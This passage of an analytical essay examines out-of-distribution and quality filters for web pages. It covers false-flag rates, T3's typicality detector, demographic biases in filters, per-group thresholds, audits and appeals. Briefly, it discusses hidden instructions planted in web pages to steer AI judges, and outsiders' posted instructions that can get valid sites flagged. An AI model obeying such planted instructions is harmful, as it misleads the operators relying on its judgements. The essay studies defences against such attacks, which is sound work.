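The defence also changed how often the models wrongly flagged legitimate sites. On 250 little-known ones, GPT-5 wrongly reported phishing on 1.2%, slightly fewer than with the simple prompt. For Gemma 3, a smaller model, the rate rose from 6.5% to 25.2%. An operator who uses this defence to protect such a model from hidden instructions might therefore reject about a quarter of the legitimate small sites it judges.

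### Getting a valid site flagged

An adversary could harm the workshop without controlling its website. Many sites publish comments, advertisements or listings from outsiders, and a single strange passage may be enough to get a page flagged. Khodayari and colleagues found 220 instructions that visitors had posted on 81 hosts, and another 2,124 in outside contributions such as job advertisements. They don't report that anyone wanted the host sites flagged, but that would happen if a filter treated one strange passage as evidence against the whole site.

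Chunking makes this easier because, if a page's most unusual chunk sets its score, one visitor's comment can determine the score of the workshop's whole catalogue. The operator can reduce this risk by scoring outside contributions separately and sending a reviewer the flagged passage instead of deleting the page.

Copying creates a similar problem for detectors that look for text resembling known phishing. If criminals copy the catalogue and their copies enter the list of bad examples, the genuine page will resemble those examples. The operator then needs the domain name or another sign of identity to tell the genuine page from the copies.

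### The case for treating the unusual as suspect

Despite these difficulties, there is a good argument for treating unusual pages as suspect. A classifier trained on known attacks may miss a new kind, so its developers must keep collecting examples. *Trust The Typical*, by Ganguly and colleagues, argues that a detector should instead learn what safe text looks like. Such a detector needs no harmful examples for training, and it may still catch a new attack that differs from safe text.

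Their detector, T3, adapts typicality, the statistical idea behind flagging text that is too predictable, to distances between embeddings. It compares new prompts with safe ones in three embedding spaces. In each space, it draws a ball around every safe prompt that reaches that prompt's k-th nearest safe neighbour. It records whether the new prompt lies inside any of these balls, and how many. It then draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. It records whether any safe prompts lie inside this ball, and what share of the safe prompts do.

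If safe and new prompts come from the same population, the ball should contain, on average, a share k/n of the safe prompts, where n is the number of new prompts. With k = 5, 1,000 new prompts and 20,000 safe ones, that is about 100 safe prompts. If the ball contains none, the new prompt may come from a different population. A second model learns which combinations of the twelve measurements are normal for safe prompts and flags prompts with any other combination.

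In the tests of T3, FPR95 is the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the harmful texts. The 2.0% mentioned earlier is T3's FPR95 on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts. The 75.2% is for DuoGuard, which Ganguly and colleagues treat as the best rival. Their table shows a lower rate for Google's Perspective API, 51.7%, but that is still far above T3's.

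### Does it detect harm or a different source?

The safe texts in that comparison were prompts for an AI assistant, so T3 may have separated them from the social media posts largely by style. The next table gives FPR95 for one version of T3 on seven of its twelve main toxicity and attack tests. The last column shows whichever rival did best on each test, a choice that favours the rivals.

| Harmful texts | Form | T3 | Best rival |
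|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Social media posts | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson | Social media posts | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments | Reader comments | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench | Requests | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | Requests | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| BeaverTails | Requests | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest | Requests | 87.6% | 73.8% |

T3 did much worse on most of the harmful texts that, like its safe examples, were requests. We would expect this if T3 relied heavily on form. But AdvBench is an exception, and harmful requests may also be harder to recognise than insults, so the pattern isn't conclusive.

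*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how easily a detector can exploit such differences. A classifier using a language model's internal representations of prompts from 18 datasets identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Another classifier separated malicious prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary tests, but only 0.912 on datasets left out of its training. This evidence is indirect, because Fomin's classifiers learned from harmful examples and T3 doesn't, but it shows that a near-perfect score can partly reflect how researchers assembled a benchmark.

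T3's performance also depends on the rest of the test batch. When thousands of posts arrive together, each post's nearest neighbours are other posts, so its ball may be too small to reach any safe prompts. In a separate comparison on four tests, FPR95 was at most 1.6% with all the measurements, but between 21% and 35% without the two that depend on the batch. A strange page that arrives alone might therefore be harder to detect.

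The over-refusal test partly addresses the source objection. It used OR-Bench, which contains both harmless requests that sound dangerous and harmful ones. T3 wrongly flagged 22% to 25% of the harmless requests when it caught 95% of the harmful ones. DuoGuard wrongly flagged 43.5% and LlamaGuard 14.8%. Because both kinds of request came from the same benchmark, T3 was probably detecting more than a change of source.

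But for this test, Ganguly and colleagues used 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless requests as T3's safe examples. An operator rarely has thousands of examples of the valid pages that a detector tends to flag. T3 might have flagged far more of the harmless requests if its safe examples had been ordinary prompts.

T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests disguised as students' questions, although a single rewriting method produced them all and may have left a recognisable style. But T3 and the methods compared with it performed near chance on a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot replies, where the preferred replies also contained profanity. A more direct test would use OffensEval's inoffensive posts as the safe texts, so that the safe and offensive texts came from the same source.

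### What would change on the web

T3's tests used prompts and model outputs, which vary much less than web pages. A reference set for the web would need shops, forums, court records and poems in many languages, and legitimate pages of any kind missing from the set would look suspicious. Long pages would have to be split into chunks. Harmful pages that imitate ordinary ones would look safe to the detector.

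False flags would also matter more. Suppose 3% of pages are harmful, which is within the range Mendu and colleagues estimated for toxic pages, and the detector catches 95% of them. If it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless pages, about 60% of the pages it flags are harmful. If it wrongly flags 23%, as T3 did on OffensEval without its batch measurements, only about 11% are.

Safe text changes over time too. *CyberCane* (2026) tested phishing detectors on emails, with thresholds meant to flag 1% of legitimate messages. When the legitimate mail came from a different population, the detectors exceeded that limit by 9 to 94 times. Trained and embedding-based detectors caught at least as large a share of the attacks after a language model rewrote them. Scoring messages by their similarity to known phishing reduced the excess by 2.7 to 6.1 times, because the score no longer depended on legitimate mail.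 This method reverses T3's approach and is weak against attacks unlike any on record.

An operator can use both an OOD test and ordinary security checks. The OOD test may catch a new attack that resembles no known example, or a careless imitation full of strange code. Pages it flags can go to slower checks of their domain, their rendered appearance and the copy that visitors receive, as in the layered screening of pages for AI agents. Pages that pass should still go through the ordinary security checks, because otherwise the most accurate imitations would be the most likely to get through.

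## Which valid sites are wrongly excluded

A pipeline can lose valid sites even without an adversary. Better detection reduces false flags, but it can also make the system discard more valid pages for being unusual.

Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 valid craft catalogues, of which 400 resemble the evaluation model's training pages and 600 don't. A detector that flags 5% of the familiar pages and 60% of the unfamiliar ones will flag 20 + 360 = 380 catalogues. An improved detector that flags 1% of the familiar pages and 90% of the unfamiliar ones will flag 4 + 540 = 544. If the system discards every flagged page, the improved detector excludes 164 more valid catalogues than the first.

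The best evidence on which valid sites are wrongly excluded comes from tests of quality, toxicity and language filters, so it is only indirect evidence about out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. Many of these filters favour text that resembles a chosen reference set, and detectors that do the same probably exclude some of the same valid sites.

### Ten filters and 10.3 million websites

The failure rates given earlier for the Gopher rules come from a larger study by Lucy and colleagues of whose pages such filters remove. They searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for websites with an "about" page and found 10.3 million. They used software to extract each site's subject from that page, along with whether the site belonged to a person or an organisation and, where stated, the owner's occupation and the site's country. They then ran ten filters on another randomly chosen page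 from each site.

Four of the filters were classifiers trained to give high scores to certain reference texts, such as Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit. The others were CCNet's perplexity score, the Gopher rules and four language identifiers. Developers use different cutoffs for the scores, so the researchers simulated two extremes, one that kept only the top 10% of pages and one that removed only the bottom 10%. Two of the language identifiers gave too many pages the same score to apply these cutoffs, so each had a single cutoff, which removed 5.2% of pages for CLD2 and 8.7% for langdetect.

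The Gopher rules include their own thresholds. The table shows the share of pages the rules removed from some of the least and most affected groups.

| Grouped by | Removed least | Removed most |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law 19%, personal blogs 19%, insurance and dental care 20% | Fashion 47%, furniture and jewellery 42%, online stores 40% |
| Owner's occupation | Counsellors 16%, psychotherapists 17% | Jewellery designers 42%, production designers 40%, illustrators 38% |
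| Region | Northern Europe 26%, Western Europe 26% | Eastern Asia 31%, Southern Asia 30% |

A third of the fashion pages failed the length rule, a quarter failed the repetition rule, and a fifth lacked the required common English words. For law pages, the figures were 13%, 9% and 5%. The researchers read a sample of pages from topics with low English scores and found pages like the spoon catalogue, with lists of product names and specifications from sites whose original content was probably highly visual.

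Each classifier's reference texts affected which topics it kept most often. Under the strict cutoff, which kept 10% of all pages, a filter that ignored subject would keep 10% of every topic. The classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 32% of news and media pages. The one trained on Wikipedia kept 17% of those pages and 26% of pages about research and universities. Under the lenient cutoff, which removed 10% of all pages, the classifier trained on pages cited by Wikipedia removed 24% of pages from self-described crafters, and another classifier removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. Pages from owners in less prestigious occupations also tended to get lower quality scores, although this effect was small.

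The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', and the other filters also favoured individuals on average. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. Many organisations sell products, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, which remained within most topics. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, with more numbers and symbols among their words.

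These are removal rates, not rates of wrongful exclusion, because nobody judged whether the removed pages were valid. A short page from a shop may be a good product description or an empty template. The study also tested each filter alone, but a real pipeline applies several in sequence.

### English pages from outside the English-speaking world

The language identifier CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site in Eastern Asia as one from a site in Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of the gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites fell into a single low-scoring topic about products and equipment. But after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and page length, Asian sites still had the lowest English scores from all four language identifiers. A country's filter scores had no significant relationship with the size of its economy.

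The researchers examined the paragraphs that the identifiers had labelled as not English. Some were in English but had been mislabelled because they were full of foreign names of people, places and products. Others were in another language because the page mixed languages or included a translation. A site owner who publishes in both English and a local language can therefore have the English text excluded too.

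The study probably understates this problem, because its sample left out pages that fastText had scored at 0.5 or below for English. The spoon catalogue would probably have been left out too, since half its text is in Welsh.

### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Differences in wealth and education can also affect scores. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI described for GPT-3. The filter is a logistic regression trained to tell Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit apart from ordinary crawled text. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, whose postcodes they could match with census data.

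The filter gave higher average scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas, though each effect was modest. With everything else equal, a newspaper from a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points lower than one from a school in an entirely urban county. Doubling local house prices added 1 point, and doubling the number of pupils added 0.6.

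With these effects combined, the fitted formula predicts a score about 14 points higher for an urban school with 2,000 pupils, house prices of $800,000 and 60% of local adults holding degrees than for a rural school with 250 pupils, house prices of $100,000 and 20% of adults holding degrees. But these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and subject matter had a much larger effect on individual articles. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food.

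Such differences are harder to accept because the filter also did poorly at measuring qualities readers value. It gave about the same range of scores to 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets as to 7,700 from unreliable ones. Its scores for English-proficiency essays correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks and depended mainly on which question the candidate had answered. It also scored prize-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

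### African American Language

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web documents in African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English used by many Black Americans, and on an equal number in White Mainstream English, the variety found in sources such as Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters gave the White Mainstream English documents higher scores on average.

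The comparison used average scores, so it doesn't show how many documents a real cutoff would remove. The two groups also differed in length, with averages of about 510 and 785. Lucy and colleagues found that most filters score longer pages higher, so length may explain part of the gap in scores.

A more serious difficulty is that Deas and colleagues selected the documents with a classifier developed on tweets, using those to which it gave a probability of at least 0.8 of being African American Language. Native speakers who checked documents from another web corpus, C4, found features of African American Language in fewer than a third of those that scored this high. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Some of the filters may therefore have been marking down keyword spam rather than a dialect.

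### Filters that look for harm

Toxicity filters and quality filters can exclude different people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, collected about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people from each of five samples of Common Crawl and checked which mentions seven filters would remove. A list of sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. But a quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 33.1% of the mentions of Western women and 44.6% of those of Western men. Using both filters wouldn't cancel out these losses, because the filters affect different pages.

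*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The sexual-word list had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Llama-Guard, a moderation model from Meta, labelled 38.1% of the transgender mentions and 21.5% of the cisgender mentions unsafe. These rates can't be applied to all such mentions, because the sample excluded sentences that all four filters had passed.

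Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and said they would keep 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. A toxicity classifier had flagged a sentence about how a clinician scrapes a wart to examine it, but an annotator wanted to keep it for people with the condition. The 88.5% figure is probably not typical of filtered text, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

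### Why small or varied groups attract flags

Simulations of anomaly detectors provide more direct evidence. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, generated two groups of 1,000 points each, with the same share of genuine outliers. They then changed one group and measured how often four detectors falsely flagged its ordinary members. Unlike most web detection, which compares new pages with a reference set, these detectors looked for outliers within a single dataset.

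When researchers randomly deleted up to 80% of one group, an isolation forest falsely flagged more of its remaining members, because random cuts separate sparse points more easily. An autoencoder, a network that compresses each point and flags those it reconstructs badly, did the same because rare points had little influence on its training. The local outlier factor, which adjusts for differences in density, instead falsely flagged more of the larger group.

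The results changed when one group consisted of many small subgroups. The local outlier factor flagged more and more of these subgroups, and eventually stopped flagging any members of the other group. The isolation forest did much better. So a detector that is fair to a small group may be unfair to a varied one, and a collection of craft sites in a minority language could be both small and varied.

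Ding and colleagues argue that better data won't always solve this problem, because some groups really are smaller or more varied. But faulty data can make it worse. In another simulation, noisier measurements for one group led to more false flags when the genuine outliers were scattered. An extractor that handles shop pages badly could have the same effect.

Human writing may be one such varied group. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that the average cosine distance between pairs of texts in an embedding space was 0.47 for human-written texts and 0.30 for AI-written ones. In a second collection, which included texts altered to evade detection, the distances were 0.87 and 0.19. The average distance between human-written and AI-written texts in that collection was 0.79, so the human texts were, on average, further from one another than from the AI-written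 ones.

Zeng and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that treats AI-written text as familiar and flags human writing as unusual. On the first collection, it had an AUROC of 0.983. An operator could build the same detector by accident if AI-written pages came to dominate a reference set, and human-written sites would then be more likely to be flagged. The size of this effect depends on the embedding model. Zeng and colleagues used one with contrastive training, which moves selected texts closer together and others further apart. Another model might show a smaller difference.

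The researchers also argue that no limited sample can cover the variety of human writing. They prove that a classifier can perform almost perfectly on the human texts it trained on but much worse on human writing in general, if human writing is far more varied than those texts. A reference set drawn from a few well-known publishers would have the same weakness.

### What filtering achieves

Despite these losses, filtering can improve the models trained on the remaining text. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained billion-parameter language models on filtered and unfiltered web text. Filtering with a classifier trained on a single language raised average benchmark accuracy from 40.2% to 41.9% for Chinese and from 36.4% to 37.5% for Spanish. These gains are modest, but DeepMind also found that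 its Gopher rules helped, so an operator who stopped filtering altogether would probably lose some performance.

Some text that appears to represent a group misrepresents it. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers of African American Language to judge documents from C4 that had features of the dialect and had passed C4's banned-word filter. The judges thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in marketing. The judges also considered 28.9% of the remaining texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce, although they often disagreed about which ones. Inappropriate and stereotyped texts were both more common before filtering, so the filter had removed some material that speakers of the dialect wouldn't want to keep.

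Stranisci and Hardmeier found that a quality classifier trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of those that toxicity filters had flagged, so an operator can't justify the classifier's exclusions on safety grounds.

People may also disagree about what counts as harm. Among the 500 sentences they read, the two students marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because the ads treated women as commodities, and chose to keep others because removing them would make sex workers less visible. A filter can't satisfy both judgements, so the operator has to decide which matters more for the task.

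### Broadening the reference set

The most obvious remedy is to add examples of the missing pages to the reference set. As with recalibration, the operator should first check that the evaluation model scores such pages accurately. If it doesn't, the model needs retraining too.

Broader training doesn't necessarily make a quality filter worse. When Turki and colleagues replaced their single-language classifiers with one trained on many languages, accuracy rose again, to 42.4% for Chinese and 38.6% for Spanish. A classifier trained only on Nordic languages selected slightly better French training text than one trained on French.

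These results don't isolate the effect of adding languages, because the multilingual classifier also used more kinds of reference text. The researchers also warn that scale alone doesn't guarantee stable results. For French, they needed to tune the share of pages kept or train the classifier against fluent but uninformative pages. The benchmarks measured the resulting language model's abilities, so they don't show whether fewer valid sites were lost.

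Gururangan and colleagues recommend including more genres and deliberately collecting text from underrepresented people. They also argue that no corpus suits every purpose. A broader reference set makes more kinds of page look normal, including, for some tasks, pages the operator has good reason to reject.

### Measuring errors by group

A detector can have a low overall error rate and still wrongly exclude a large share of a small group of pages. Suppose it checks a million in-distribution pages, 2% of which are bilingual.

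| Pages | Number | Falsely flagged | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25% |
| All others | 980,000 | 45,000 | 4.6% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% |

The detector meets a 5% target even though it flags a quarter of the bilingual pages. Reducing that rate to 4.6% would lower the overall rate by only 0.4 percentage points, so an operator who watched only the overall rate would hardly notice the improvement. The Open Pangram detector's errors on bilingual pages show that gaps this large occur.

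A random calibration set probably contains too few pages from small groups to measure the gap precisely. In a set of 1,000 pages, only about 20 would be bilingual. If the detector flagged 5 of those, the true flagging rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. With 400 bilingual pages, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. The operator therefore has to collect extra pages from small groups.

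One way to summarise the gaps is to add up how far each group's false-flag rate is from the overall rate. For the table above, the sum is 20 + 0.4 = 20.4 points. *FairReL* (2026), which describes a detector of faked face images, uses this sum as its main measure of fairness because real faces vastly outnumber fakes and the main harm is calling a real face fake. Valid pages also outnumber bad ones in many crawls, so the measure suits those crawls too, but even an unusually low false-flag rate in one group increases the sum.

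The share of each group's pages that is flagged is easier to measure because nobody has to label the pages. *FairOD* (2020) calls this the flag rate. But a high flag rate may be correct if more of the group's pages are OOD. Equal flag rates don't guarantee equal treatment either. In the simulations by Ding and colleagues, a detector designed to equalise flag rates still falsely flagged more of the group with many small subgroups.

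To measure wrongful exclusion, the operator needs the share of each group's valid pages that the system finally discards, including pages it correctly flagged as unusual. Neither rate measures this share. If people restore most of the flagged bilingual pages, the system may end up discarding few of them despite a 25% false-flag rate.

Pages are sometimes difficult to divide into groups. Software can usually recognise an online shop or a bilingual page, but guesses about authors can be unreliable, as the mistaken dialect labels in *Data Caricatures* show. Gururangan and colleagues add that tracking authors' backgrounds on a large scale would involve invasive surveillance. Operators can often group pages by language, type and country instead.

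### Separate thresholds for different groups

If a single threshold flags too many valid bilingual pages, the operator can set a separate threshold for them using only bilingual calibration pages. Setting it to accept 95% of those calibration pages would lower the false-flag rate for bilingual pages from 25% to about 5%. The operator can do the same with the conformal p-values described earlier by comparing each new page only with calibration pages from its own group.

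A looser threshold for bilingual pages means the system catches fewer OOD pages in that group. Suppose the detector scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and OOD pages score on average 2.5 standard deviations above ordinary English-only pages. The common threshold from the example would catch about 79% of OOD pages, while the looser one would catch only 44% of the OOD pages it is applied to. Better embeddings for Welsh might reduce the false flags without this loss, because they would separate valid bilingual pages from OOD pages more clearly.

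Each group also needs its own calibration set. With 99 pages and a 5% cutoff, the actual false-flag rate would be between about 1.7% and 10% for 95% of calibration sets. Very small groups may have to share a threshold with similar groups. Spammers could exploit a looser threshold by adding a few lines of Welsh to their pages, so the operator should assign groups using features that are hard to fake.

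*Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024), which studies how to identify the groups that online comments target, proves that a detector can have both equal error rates and equal accuracy across groups only if the condition it detects is equally common in every group. For example, if a detector catches 60% of OOD pages and falsely flags 5% of familiar ones in each of two groups, it will be less accurate in the group with the higher share of OOD pages.

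| Share of the group that is OOD | Correct decisions | Share of flags that are OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.3% | 20% |
| 30% | 84.5% | 84% |

If flagged pages were removed automatically, 80% of the removals in the first group would be mistakes, compared with 16% in the second. The operator has to decide which kind of equality matters for the task. For wrongful exclusion, the false-flag rate is a sensible starting point because it measures how likely an ordinary page is to be flagged.

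### Auditing exclusions by group

Random audits of excluded pages can reveal both kinds of loss, because the reader judges whether each page is valid instead of whether it looks familiar. But a small group needs its own sample. In the bilingual example, the group accounts for a tenth of the false flags, so a random sample of 300 false flags would include about 30 bilingual pages. That is enough to detect widespread losses, but it leaves a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points.

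Reading 300 excluded bilingual pages would narrow the margin to less than 6 points. The operator can then use the inverse-propensity weights described earlier to combine the groups into an overall estimate.

The readers must also be able to judge what they read. Someone who doesn't read Welsh can't tell a careful description in Welsh from nonsense. Even with English sentences, the two students in the study by Stranisci and colleagues disagreed about removal in 15% of cases. A second reader can show how much the estimate depends on personal judgement, and readers from the affected group may notice value that others miss.

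Publishing the results would help people who use the filter elsewhere. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers release word lists with a record of how often they flag text about different groups. An operator could do the same for an OOD detector, listing flag rates by language and type of site.

### Lower weights in place of removal

A training pipeline can also keep doubtful pages but use them less often. Lucy and colleagues report that the developers of GPT-3 and the Pile sampled pages by quality score instead of applying a fixed cutoff. Suppose a corpus contains 20 craft catalogues that all score just below a cutoff. The cutoff would remove all of them. Sampling that keeps each with a probability of 0.2 would keep four on average, with about a 1% chance of removing all 20.

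Sampling preserves some variety, but the group still loses four-fifths of its pages. If a detector gives low weights mainly to pages from small businesses, those businesses will remain underrepresented. Sampling also keeps some bad pages, so it suits a training corpus better than a moderation system that has to decide whether to show a page. Lucy and colleagues simulated cutoffs that removed every page on the wrong side, so their study doesn't show how well sampling would work.

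### Appeals

A site owner can correct mistakes that no detector would notice, such as confusion between two businesses with similar names. A search engine or moderation service could tell the owner that it has excluded the site, name the test the site failed and offer a human review. The reviewer should see the original page as well as the extracted text, since the extractor may have caused the problem.

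Appeals are much harder to offer for training corpora. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that many people don't know developers have trained language models on their web pages. Owners are even less likely to learn that a filter has left their pages out. Some may prefer not to have their work used for training, so an operator shouldn't treat every exclusion as a loss to the owner.

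Appeals also favour people with the time and knowledge to make them. Suppose a system wrongly excludes 1,000 sites from each of two groups. If 10% of owners in the first group appeal and 1% in the second, and every appeal succeeds, the operator restores 100 sites in the first group and 10 in the second. Judged by successful appeals, the problem looks ten times as large in the first group, even though the system wrongly excluded the same number of sites from each.

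For this reason, appeals can't replace random audits, but they can help auditors choose which pages to check. If the spoon workshop appeals successfully, the operator can find other excluded pages with similar embeddings and check a sample of them. That could restore other craft sites whose owners never knew the system had discarded them.
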